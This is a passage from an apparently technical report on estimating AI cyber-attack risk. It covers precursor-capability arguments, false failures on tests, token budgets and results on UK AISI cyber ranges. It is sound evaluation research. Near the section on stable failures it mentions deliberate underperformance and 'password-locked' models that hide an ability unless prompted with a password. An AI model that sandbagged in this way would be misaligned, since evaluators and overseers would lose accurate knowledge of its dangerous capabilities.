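If w is 0.8 and q is 5%, the risk is 1%. A developer who wants to keep the risk below 0.1% with the same q needs w to be at least 0.98. (If the model may have the precursor after all, because its failure was a false one, the risk is higher than the formula gives.)

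The developer has to say whether q refers to one attempt or to the whole deployment. If q is 5% per attempt and users make 100 independent attempts, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once if an alternative route exists. The risk then rises from 1% to nearly 20%, which is almost all of 1 − w. An alternative route exists for all the attempts or for none of them, so the factor 1 − w applies once to the whole deployment rather than separately to each attempt.

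Engineers use a formula of the same form for safety systems with two channels, one of which is so simple that it might be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied these systems in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. According to *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, the chance that both channels fail is at most the failure probability of the ordinary channel times the probability that the simple one is not perfect. The probability that the simple channel is perfect corresponds to w.

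Estimating w and q separately can easily give the wrong product. Suppose there is an equal chance that real company networks are well kept or badly kept. If they are well kept, w is 0.98 and q is 1%, so the risk is 0.02%. If they are badly kept, w is 0.5 and q is 25%, so the risk is 12.5%. The overall risk is the average, about 6.3%. A developer who first averaged w to 0.74 and q to 13% would get 3.4%, which is too low because it ignores that q is high when w is low. The right value of q is the success rate in the cases where the ordering fails, which are mostly badly kept networks.

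#### Where w can come from

As the example of the twenty models showed, failures on the threat task hardly change w. The record of similar precursor claims is better evidence about w. Littlewood and Strigini considered a software development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. Someone who began with no idea how reliable it was should give the next use a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. If evaluators checked 20 precursor claims on intermediate tasks and every one held, w would be about 0.95. If three of the 20 failed, it would be about 0.82. Reaching 0.98 would take 48 claims with no failures, and published hold-out tests are far too few for that.

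This assumes that the threat task is the same kind of task as those in the record. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about new software, because engineers had no convincing way to measure how similar two products were. Evaluators also have no convincing way to measure how similar practice networks are to real ones.

Task analysis can also give a value for w, such as the 0.55 from the example of the 40 professionals. With q at 5%, the risk is then about 2.3%. A logical argument could put w close to 1, but such arguments usually apply to precursors that current models already have.

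The argument for w could contain a mistake, whatever its source. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examined safety assessments of particle physics experiments, points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. When the stated risk is very small, most of the real risk can come from the chance that the argument is flawed. For example, if a developer's argument for w = 0.98 has a 5% chance of being unsound, and w would be 0.5 without it, the overall w is 0.956. The risk is then 0.22%, more than twice the 0.1% target.

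*Probing the Improbable* mentions the objection that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can disprove the risk of dropping a pencil. But even if an argument that pencils are safe were flawed, nobody would have a reason to expect disaster, so q is negligible in that case. It might not be negligible for a capable AI model that fails one precursor test.

#### Reporting how much the answer depends on w

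At a minimum, Littlewood and Strigini wanted risk assessments to include sensitivity and worst-case analyses for figures that engineers could not demonstrate. For a precursor claim, a small table does most of this:

| Probability that the precursor is necessary (w) | Risk if q = 1% | Risk if q = 5% | Risk if q = 20% | Risk if q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
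| 0.95 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |

The last column follows their suggestion to assume that the system fails whenever a doubtful assumption is false. This is probably too pessimistic for most models, but the resulting limit doesn't depend on an estimate of q.

A developer could also report the lowest w that would meet the target, which is 1 − target/q. For a target of 0.1%, this is 0.9 if q is 1% and 0.995 if q is 20%. A regulator who disagrees with the developer about w can then see whether the disagreement affects the decision. If q is below the target, the developer doesn't need the precursor argument.

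#### Adding failed attempts to w

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine w with the results of attempts at the threat task. Salako and Muhammad discuss a simple case in which the assessor gives a probability that the software is free of faults and assumes nothing about its failure rate if it has faults. Similarly, an AI developer gives a value for w and assumes nothing about q, here the chance of success per attempt.

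Suppose w is 0.8 and the model has failed 100 independent attempts. Whatever the developer believes about q, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at most 0.084%. The worst case is a q of about 1.1%, at which 100 failures would be unsurprising, yet later attempts could still succeed often enough to be dangerous. A uniform prior for q gives a risk of 0.0024%, about 35 times lower.

That result is reassuring for one attempt but not for a deployment. The worst-case chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 15%, not far below the developer's starting estimate of a 20% chance that an alternative route exists. It would take about 10,000 failed attempts to bring this figure down to 0.8%. A single success would show that the precursor isn't necessary, and if the developer had stated no other belief, the worst case would then be a model that succeeds nearly every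 time.

### Failing every milestone

Running the whole threat task thousands of times is expensive, so evaluators may prefer to test each milestone from a prepared state. If the agent fails every run, the milestone method gives an estimate of zero, but the agent's real chance of success is probably higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a *clean sheet* and calculate the risk limit it supports.

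Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. In a task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models each made ten unaided runs at each of four milestones, and every run failed. Using uniform priors, Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the task in one trial was below one in 2,700. An attacker could keep trying, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

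| What a failed attempt costs the agent | Attempts covered by the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| All its progress, by a simple calculation | 169 |
| All its progress, by a computer-assisted proof | 185 |
| Only the attempt itself | 10 |

The first step in the simple calculation is to find the highest success rates that fit the record. With 40 failures spread evenly, the product of the four rates is greatest when each is 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or about 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. An agent that loses its progress after every failure must pass all four in a row to finish, and in B attempts such a run can start at only B − 3 places. Its chance of finishing is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% up to B = 169.

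This slightly overstates the risk, because a new run can't start while another is still going. The computer-assisted proof uses the exact probability for every combination of success rates that fits the record, which extends the limit to 185 attempts.

An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, in any of its attempts. At 8.8% each, it has about a 0.8% chance of getting four in ten attempts, and an eleventh attempt raises the chance above 1%. By the 169th attempt, its chance of having finished would exceed 99.9%. So the same 40 failures can support a useful limit or almost none, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. For an attack on a company network, the limit of ten attempts is often more realistic, because an intruder with a stolen password can usually use it again.

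The amount of testing needed differs even more for larger deployments. To show that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of finishing four milestones in a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures if every failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

#### The conditions

These limits rely on the conditions already described for results from prepared states: no skipped milestones, no alternative route, and the transport assumption. The transport assumption has to hold after every possible history of the attack, not just on average.

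Multiplying the average success rates at two milestones can understate the risk when both depend on a shared cause, such as good instructions from the user. If a fraction r of attacks have good instructions, and only those attacks pass each milestone, multiplying gives a risk of r², but the true risk is r.

With four milestones, the risk is still r, but the product is r⁴. The 40 failures in the published record are compatible with an r of 8.8%, so an agent with such a shared cause could have an 8.8% chance of finishing within four attempts. That is nearly nine times the 1% limit that the record was supposed to support for 169 attempts. The evaluators would have learned no more than from 40 failures at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues accept this, and cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion for software components whose failures can depend on each other in any way.

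Evaluators could look for shared causes by varying the instructions, tools and starting states and checking whether success at one milestone tends to coincide with success at others. This is difficult when there are no successes, but they could use a stronger model or easier versions of the milestones.

A clean record on the planned milestones would look the same even if a password in a shared folder gave the agent an alternative route. The record therefore can't confirm the assumed order of milestones, on which the 1% limit depends. The weighted formula can account for this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an alternative route exists and that it would raise the agent's risk to 5%. That contributes 1% to the total risk. Applying the 1% limit to the other 80% of cases contributes 0.8%, for a total of 1.8%. Even if further milestone testing reduced the 0.8% to zero, the 1% from the alternative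 route would remain.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Tests alone don't provide w, and they often don't provide q. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI get numbers of this kind from experts. They choose attack scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.

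Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers with little or no AI, then estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. For each quantity, they give a most likely value and a range. They follow a process adapted from the *Delphi method*, in which people revise their estimates after seeing those of others. A computer then draws many random values from the ranges and calculates the total harm for each draw.

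This approach accounts for the number of attempts, which a precursor argument usually leaves out. If 50 attackers each make 20 independent attempts a year and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in the year is 63%. A developer who reported only the 0.1% would greatly understate the risk.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI against which to check such models. They also point out that when probabilities are attached to a safety case, high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. They believe they can still reach conclusions with high confidence by using ranges and repeated simulation. That seems too optimistic where a precursor is involved. Simulation carries forward the uncertainty experts expressed, but if no scenario includes the password in the shared folder,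 no simulated attack will use it.

The remedy is to ask experts directly for the chance that the model succeeds by a route that isn't on the list. They may estimate it poorly. In the laboratory trial, the forecast for novices with language models was about five times too high. If q were wrong by that factor in either direction, a reported risk of 1% would really be 0.2% or 5%.

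## Whether a failed precursor test shows a missing ability

The formula risk = (1 − w) × q applies to a model that certainly lacks the precursor, but a developer knows only that the model failed a test. If w is 0.98 and q is 5%, the formula gives a risk of 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 9% chance that the model has the precursor despite failing the test, and that models with the precursor complete the threat task 30% of the time. The risk is then about 2.8%. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the test was wrong, so a stronger case that the precursor is necessary would hardly reduce it.

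A model can fail a precursor test even though it has the ability being tested (a false failure). It can also pass without the ability (a *lucky pass*), for example by guessing the answer or finding it in a file that the evaluators forgot to delete.

### How errors distort a test of order

Suppose the precursor is necessary for the threat task and 20 models have passed that task. All 20 must then have the precursor. If the precursor test wrongly fails 10% of models that have it, about two of the 20 will fail and look like counterexamples. The chance of at least one such failure is 88%, so an evaluator who rejects the claim of necessity at the first failure will usually reject a true claim.

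The evaluator could tolerate a few misses. To keep the chance of rejecting a true ordering below 5%, they would have to reject it only after five or more misses among the 20 models. But they would then often fail to reject a false ordering. If one in ten successful models really lacks the precursor, five or more misses will appear only about a third of the time.

Lucky guesses on the precursor test hide real counterexamples. If the test is a single question with four options, a model that lacks the skill will pass a quarter of the time by guessing, so a quarter of the counterexamples will be missed.

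A lucky success on the threat task itself should usually count. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs, which rules out one-off successes. That standard is sensible for tracking progress, but a model that succeeds 10% of the time would miss it 92% of the time, and a model that gets into a company's network by luck has still got in. Evaluators of a threat task should discard a success only if the scoring was faulty.

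If the false-failure rate is high, a few misses don't refute the ordering, but a failed test is also weaker evidence that the model a developer wants to release lacks the ability. The last column of this table assumes that the model was equally likely to have or lack the ability before the test, and that models without the ability never pass.

| False-failure rate | Expected misses among 20 successes if the ordering is true | Probability that a model which fails once lacks the ability |
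|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 99% |
| 10% | 2 | 91% |
| 30% | 6 | 77% |

Evaluators can easily use one rate for the first purpose and another for the second without noticing. When a model passes the threat task but fails the precursor test, they will naturally read its transcripts for a reason to discount the failure, such as a broken tool. They have less reason to look when a model fails both, even though an argument that the model lacks the ability relies on those failures. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance what justifies discounting a failure and apply that standard to every failed precursor test, including when the model also fails the threat task.

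### Tests from educational research

In the 1960s and 1970s, education researchers worked on the same problem when they tested whether pupils must have one skill before they can learn another. They called this arrangement a *learning hierarchy*. Whelan's thesis on teaching chemical calculations describes the main methods. The simplest was to count the pupils who had a skill without its supposed prerequisite, and reject the order if the count exceeded a preset limit. This method could not distinguish real exceptions from measurement errors.

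White and Clark (1973), in *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement*, dealt with this by giving each pupil at least two questions on each skill. With two questions per skill, the *critical cell* contains pupils who got both questions on the upper skill right and both on the lower skill wrong. If, as the hypothesis states, nobody has the upper skill without the lower one, only errors can put a pupil in that cell.

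Their model divides the population into people with neither skill, both skills, only the lower skill or only the upper skill. For each skill, it includes two probabilities of a correct answer, one for people who have the skill and one for people who don't. The researchers use these to calculate how many pupils should land in the critical cell by error, then compare that with the actual number. To avoid rejecting a true order, they assume that a pupil who gets one lower question right has the lower skill and that a pupil who gets only one upper question right lacks the upper skill.

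A second exercise helps show how often models fail despite having the ability. Suppose 100 models each attempt two exploit-writing exercises, and 54 solve both, 12 solve one and 34 solve neither. If no model passes by luck, the 12 have the ability but failed one exercise anyway. The ratio of 12 to 54 matches a false-failure rate of 10% per exercise, at which a model with the ability would solve both exercises 81% of the time, exactly one 18% of the time and neither 1% of the time. If a miss means failing both exercises instead of a single one, the expected number of false misses among 20 models that passed the threat task falls from two to 0.2, and two misses are then enough to reject the claim that the threat task requires the ability.

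Evaluators can estimate this error rate before any model has passed the threat task. They can't yet estimate the share of models that could complete the threat task without the precursor, which is what the test is for. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to the "Test of Inclusion"* (Owston, 1979) tests the order of two skills directly by estimating the share of people who have only the upper skill. When no model has passed the threat task, none can have passed it while failing the precursor test, whatever the precursor is. The test therefore could not reject the claim that a precursor is necessary, even if the precursor were unrelated to the threat task.

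In 1976, C. M. Dayton and G. B. Macready published a method that tests a whole hierarchy at once. As Whelan explains, it starts with the patterns of skills that the hierarchy allows. With four skills in a fixed order, a person can have none, only the first, the first two, the first three or all four, so the hierarchy allows five of the 16 possible patterns. The method estimates the share of people with each allowed pattern, along with the rates of guessing (passing without the skill) and forgetting (failing despite having it). These estimates predict how often each of the 16 patterns should appear in the results, and a chi-square test measures how well the prediction fits.

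Researchers can also use the method to compare rival hierarchies on the same data. Suppose the skills are exploit writing and network takeover. The ordering allows models with neither, with exploit writing alone or with both. The rival adds models that can do only the takeover. If every model has failed the takeover, the best fit under the rival gives this extra group a share of zero, so the two hierarchies fit equally well. (One exercise per skill wouldn't be enough even with successes, because the results would supply three independent proportions from which to estimate two shares and two error rates.)

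The version that Whelan used applies one guessing rate and one forgetting rate to every skill. This is hard to believe for AI models, since a ten-hour takeover offers many more chances to make a mistake than a short exercise. White and Clark's model allows different rates for the two skills, but it compares skills only in pairs. Barton (1980), in *A Simple Technique for Improving the Quality of Parameter Estimates*, wrote that both methods "suffer from serious inadequacies" and obtained estimates that fitted the data better than those from Dayton and Macready's procedure.

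These methods also need more varied data than AI evaluators are likely to have. White recommended at least 150 pupils. Whelan listed as a limitation that his pupils were mostly of high ability, because a test of order needs people who differ on every skill. There are far fewer than 150 independent families of AI models.

Another objection concerns the idea that someone either has a skill or doesn't. *Forgetting, Guessing, and Mastery* (1978), an article on Macready and Dayton's related models, calls this "idealistic" and questions whether it plausibly describes what happens when a person answers a question. The article was about school tests, but the doubt applies to AI too. A model that writes a working exploit in 30% of attempts doesn't clearly have or lack the skill. An attacker who lets it try five times will get at least one working exploit 83% of the time, so for safety purposes it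 has the ability. But an evaluator who makes only one attempt will most likely record a failure.

### From a failure to an inability

A developer making an inability argument needs to estimate the probability that a model that fails the test lacks the precursor. Suppose the evaluators start with even odds that a model has the precursor, the false-failure rate is 10%, and models without the precursor never pass. Out of 200 such models, the 100 that lack the precursor all fail, and so do ten of the 100 that have it. A model that fails therefore has a 100/110, or 91%, probability of lacking the precursor.

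If the model also fails a second test, and false failures on the two tests are independent, we would expect only one of the 100 capable models to fail both, so the probability that the model lacks the ability rises to 100/101, or 99%. But if whatever caused the first false failure also causes the second, all ten capable models that failed the first test fail again, and the probability stays at 91%.

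A real test is likely to fall between those extremes. The middle column below shows a case in which 5% of capable models fail every time because of a fault in the set-up, and the other false failures are independent. The total false-failure rate on a single test is still 10%.

| Failures in a row | All errors independent | Some shared cause | All errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
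| 2 | 99% | 95.0% | 91% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.2% | 91% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 95.2% | 91% |

When failures can share a cause, such as a faulty set-up, repeating the same test soon stops helping. The probability that the model lacks the ability is 95.2% after ten failures, the same as after three, because the remaining doubt is about whether the set-up caused the failures.

Many causes of false failure affect several tests at once. In its guidelines for eliciting capabilities, METR lists agent software that accidentally cuts off the instructions, tools that don't work, wrong token or time limits, and models that refuse on ethical grounds. Refusals are a particular problem when testing precursors to dangerous tasks. A model trained to refuse requests for exploits may refuse every exploit-writing exercise in the suite. Evaluators who counted each refusal as independent evidence of inability would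 become very confident that the model can't write exploits, when a small amount of fine-tuning might be enough to make it do so.

### When the token budget decides the result

A *token budget* limits how much text an agent can read and write before the evaluators stop it. If the budget is too small for a task, every run will fail for the same reason.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that models solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. UK AISI had earlier measured cyber time horizons with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that budget, evaluators would have recorded all of these tasks as failures, however many times they repeated the runs.

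Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated frontier horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly two hours to 14. The longest task in the suite when UK AISI described it in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. Even so, the token budget has a large effect on the estimate. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

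The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer who forecast from the smaller budget would overestimate how long an inability argument will hold.

#### A false order

Giving every task the same token budget can make an order appear where there is none. On UK AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI found this pattern even when it looked only at the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task. A ten-hour task therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

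Suppose that of 100 models, 60 can write an exploit in a one-hour exercise, 50 can complete a ten-hour takeover if they have enough tokens, and 30 can do both. The other 20 models that can complete the takeover don't need an exploit, so being able to write one is not a necessary precursor.

Now suppose the evaluators stop every run at 2.5 million tokens, but most models need 10 million for the takeover. Only the five most efficient models finish in time, and all five can also write exploits, which looks like support for the ordering. The table also includes the 20 counterexamples, but it records them as failing the takeover because the evaluators stopped their runs too early.

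Unequal budgets can produce the opposite error. Suppose evaluators allow 100 million tokens for the takeover but only one million for the exploit exercise, because the exercise looks short. Any model that needs two million tokens for the exercise will fail it, but some of those models may complete the takeover and make a true ordering look false. Giving both tasks the same budget would bring back the first error. Each task needs a budget large enough that more tokens wouldn't change the result.

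Evaluators may not have reached such a budget for cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, measured how quickly success was still rising at the limit of each test. On 71 narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Even a flattened curve is weak evidence about any one precursor. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the final doubling of the budget. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success adds 0.28 points. A model could therefore solve a task for the first time during that doubling and its curve would still count as nearly flat, so the developer needs to look at the results for the precursor itself.

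More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the scores of all six models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget. Too much reasoning can even lower the score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on competition mathematics and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. The largest budget can therefore also cause false failures, so evaluators should try a range of budgets.

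### Newer models that do worse

UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. So although a new model usually solves more tasks than its predecessor, it may not be able to do everything the old one could. However, doing worse could mean succeeding less often rather than failing every time, and UK AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming.

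Chance can produce many regressions of this kind when there are few runs. If two models each succeed at a task 60% of the time and evaluators run each one five times, the newer model will score lower about 37% of the time. A regression that persists over 50 runs would be much harder to attribute to chance.

If a newer model is the first to pass the threat task but fails a precursor test that its predecessor passed, the evaluators have an apparent counterexample. The counterexample is real if the new model has lost the ability, but the failure could be false if, for example, the new model refuses more requests or handles the old testing software badly. The predecessor's pass is a reason to suspect a false failure. Suppose it makes the evaluators 80% confident, before the test, that the new model has the ability. With a false-failure rate of 10%, one failure then gives a 71% chance that the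 ability is missing, compared with 91% if they had started at 50% confidence. A second, independent failure raises the 71% to 96%.

### How to retest a failure

Evaluators can begin with a *budget sweep*, running the precursor test at several token budgets (such as one million, ten million and 100 million) and recording why each run ended. In some tests, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, only about 1% did, and the rest ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. A run that ends in repeated answers is better evidence of inability than one cut off by the token limit.

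A sweep should also vary how evaluators divide the tokens across runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total budget across ten runs would raise the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. But on a set of advanced mathematics problems, three newer models did worse with a split budget.

A model may keep improving however large its token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that all of them kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gains eventually diminished. In such cases, a developer can say only that the model fails up to a certain budget, and then argue that an attacker is unlikely to spend more, though that argument weakens as tokens get cheaper.

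Other failures persist at any budget but still don't show that the ability is missing. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with training other AI models. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and didn't find a better one. A user might be able to supply the better strategy in a sentence. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test with hints, particularly when the task depends on one unprompted insight, as Apollo's hard precursor tasks often did.

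#### Fine-tuning and varied versions

METR recommends that evaluators sort failures by how easily they could be fixed. *Spurious* failures, such as refusals and software bugs, have a simple fix that works on almost any task. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Some failures are *trade-offs*, where a change that helps on one task causes problems on others. METR recommends that evaluators fine-tune the model and improve its tools on one set of tasks, then test it on another. They would then correct any remaining spurious failures, or count those runs as successes, and leave the real failures uncorrected.

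METR said that it had not tested whether these categories hold up, and called its recommendations informed guesses. The separate test set is still important, because a model that has practised on the exercises in the precursor test might memorise them and pass without having the ability. It also matters which version of the model takes the test. If a model takes over a network, fails the exploit exercises, and then passes them after extensive fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Only in the first case could the exploit ability still be necessary for taking over a network. For an inability argument about a model with openly released weights, the distinction hardly matters, because an attacker could do the same fine-tuning.

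Evaluators can also vary the exercises that test the precursor. If the ability is exploit writing, they could change the programming language, the type of flaw, the tools and the wording of the instructions, so that one quirk doesn't cause every failure. Ten exercises with the same faulty tool would be much less informative than three with different tools. This variation makes useful tests longer. Wilcox found in *An Approach to Measuring the Achievement or Proficiency of an Examinee* that a school proficiency test might have to be substantially longer once its designers allowed for errors on individual questions.

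#### Signs of a stable failure

Suppose a model fails the exploit exercises with budgets of one million, ten million and 100 million tokens, and most runs end with it repeating itself. Hints about where the flaw is don't help. After fine-tuning on other exploits, the model does better on easy exercises but still solves none of the hard ones. In every transcript, it misunderstands how the program stores data in memory in the same way, whichever tools it uses. This would be good evidence of a missing ability, because these checks could have revealed each likely cause of a false failure.

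The evaluators should still check that a capable model can pass their test. They could run a model that has already written exploits elsewhere through exactly the same set-up. If it fails, something is probably wrong with the test. If it passes, they have only a little evidence about the false-failure rate, since even 20 passes in 20 independent runs would be compatible with a rate of up to 13.9%. The model under test may also have quirks that the capable one lacks, such as deliberate underperformance. Evaluators could check whether their methods would overcome that by trying them on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

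METR also suggests asking another team to improve the model's performance and comparing the evaluators' conclusions with what people later get the model to do. If developers published these comparisons, they could measure how often a model that failed the test had the precursor after all, instead of assuming a figure such as 9%. For example, if later work with the same models overturned five of the 50 failures they had called stable, the figure would be at least 10%.

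## Whether the order held when two cyber ranges were first completed

A stable failure on a precursor test supports an inability argument only if the first model to pass the threat task needs the precursor. UK AISI's two simulated network attacks, known as cyber ranges, allow a partial check of this. No model completed them until the spring of 2026, and several have since done so, so evaluators can check how those models did on easier tests.

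### The first completions

"The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model's score is the number of steps it completes, usually within a budget of 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

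Mythos Preview could not complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which has seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, reports that every other model completed "Cooling Tower" in none of ten attempts. Models therefore completed the 32-step range before the seven-step one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to which of two ranges is harder.

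With only ten attempts per model, luck may partly decide which model succeeds first. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint had the same chance of finishing "The Last Ones", all three successes in their 20 attempts would still come from Mythos about 11% of the time. The newer checkpoint's six successes are much harder to attribute to luck, since the same calculation gives 0.5%.

Some earlier failures are also weak evidence, because AISI found that no model it tested could finish "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never had more than 10 million. That limit probably made no difference for GPT-4o, whose progress had levelled off well before it, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had only five runs above 10 million tokens. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, so they don't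 show whether these three models could finish the range.

### What the successful models could do on narrow tasks

AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test a particular skill, and six of them take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the same limit, and AISI found that it also solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

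These results fit the claim that a model can't complete a 20-hour attack unless it can complete an eight-hour cyber task. But if a developer had worded the claim in advance to require that a model solve all six tasks every time, with 2.5 million tokens for each, GPT-5.5 would have been a counterexample. That counterexample would have been misleading, because GPT-5.5 could do the sixth task with a larger budget.

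The results for expert-level tasks are harder to interpret. No model had completed one before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. It finished "The Last Ones" in the same round of testing, so a model does not need an 80% success rate on expert-level tasks to finish the range. The result is consistent with a 70% requirement, but it can't test a threshold that someone proposes after seeing it.

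Even with an average of 73%, Mythos Preview could also have failed some tasks on every attempt, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's two-hour tasks. If Mythos Preview never solved a particular task but still completed the range, then being able to solve that task was not necessary for completing the range. Only the results for each task could show whether this happened.

Models with similar scores on narrow tasks can also perform very differently on the ranges. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels. On "The Last Ones", it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the step counts don't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long operation. If it lacked the ability to sustain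 a long operation, long-term planning might be a better candidate precursor than any skill in the narrow suite. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has few ranges.

The security company Irregular found a similar gap with different tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on short network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, but 27% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Small error rates may explain much of the gap, since a model that passes each of 20 independent steps 94% of the time passes all 20 only 29% of the time.

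GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both groups of short tasks and 59% on the scenarios. Its score for evasion, the third group, was 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on full scenarios more than doubled between the two models while measured skill at evasion hardly changed, so better evasion was evidently not needed for that improvement. Some ability to evade might still be necessary, since both models have it.

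### A completion without the hardest exploits

The closest thing to a counterexample came in July 2026, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average (CAISI, 2026). It was also tested on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The top outcome on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code they choose. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

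If the claim were that completing the range requires the ability to write such exploits, Kimi K3 would belong in the lower-right cell of the four-cell table, like the two imaginary models that took over a network without being able to write an exploit. The correlation also appears here, since the most capable models finished the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

The strength of this counterexample depends on whether the 41 failures show that the model lacked the ability. Refusals probably don't explain them, because CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. If the 41 tasks were independent and equally difficult, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 7%. But all the tasks involve one piece of software, so a single gap in the model's knowledge could explain every failure. The assessment was also preliminary, and the testers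 ran only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model.

Kimi K3's results refute only the narrow claim that attacking a company network requires the ability to develop browser exploits. A defender of precursor tests could fairly object that nobody would name that as a requirement. The results do not refute the broader claim that an attacker needs *some* ability to exploit flaws, because Kimi K3 did make progress on the easier stages of exploit development and scored 32% overall on ExploitBench. Epoch AI makes a claim of this broader kind when it says that a cyberattack requires both finding a weakness and developing an exploit for it. However, an inability argument based on ExploitBench's top outcome would have relied on the narrow claim, and would have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3 could not finish the range.

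The claims in this table are ones that an evaluator might have made about "The Last Ones" before any model had completed it.

| Claimed requirement | Relevant result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to complete cyber tasks of eight hours or more | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete all six | Fits the claim |
| At least 80% success on expert-level tasks | Mythos Preview finished the range with 73% | Contradicts the claim |
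| Ability to write exploits that run any code in a browser engine | Kimi K3 finished once, with 0 of 41 | Contradicts the claim, unless the failures were false |
| Ability to evade defenders | The range has no defenders | Cannot test the claim |
| Ability to break in from outside | The attack starts inside the network | Cannot test the claim |

### How much the successes support the first claim

By May, two families of models had completed "The Last Ones", and both could do the eight-hour tasks. The two Mythos checkpoints are too closely related to count separately. If 95% of equally capable models could do those tasks anyway, the Bayes factor in favour of necessity is 1/0.95², or about 1.1. If only half could, the factor is 4, which would raise someone's confidence in necessity from 50% to 80%.

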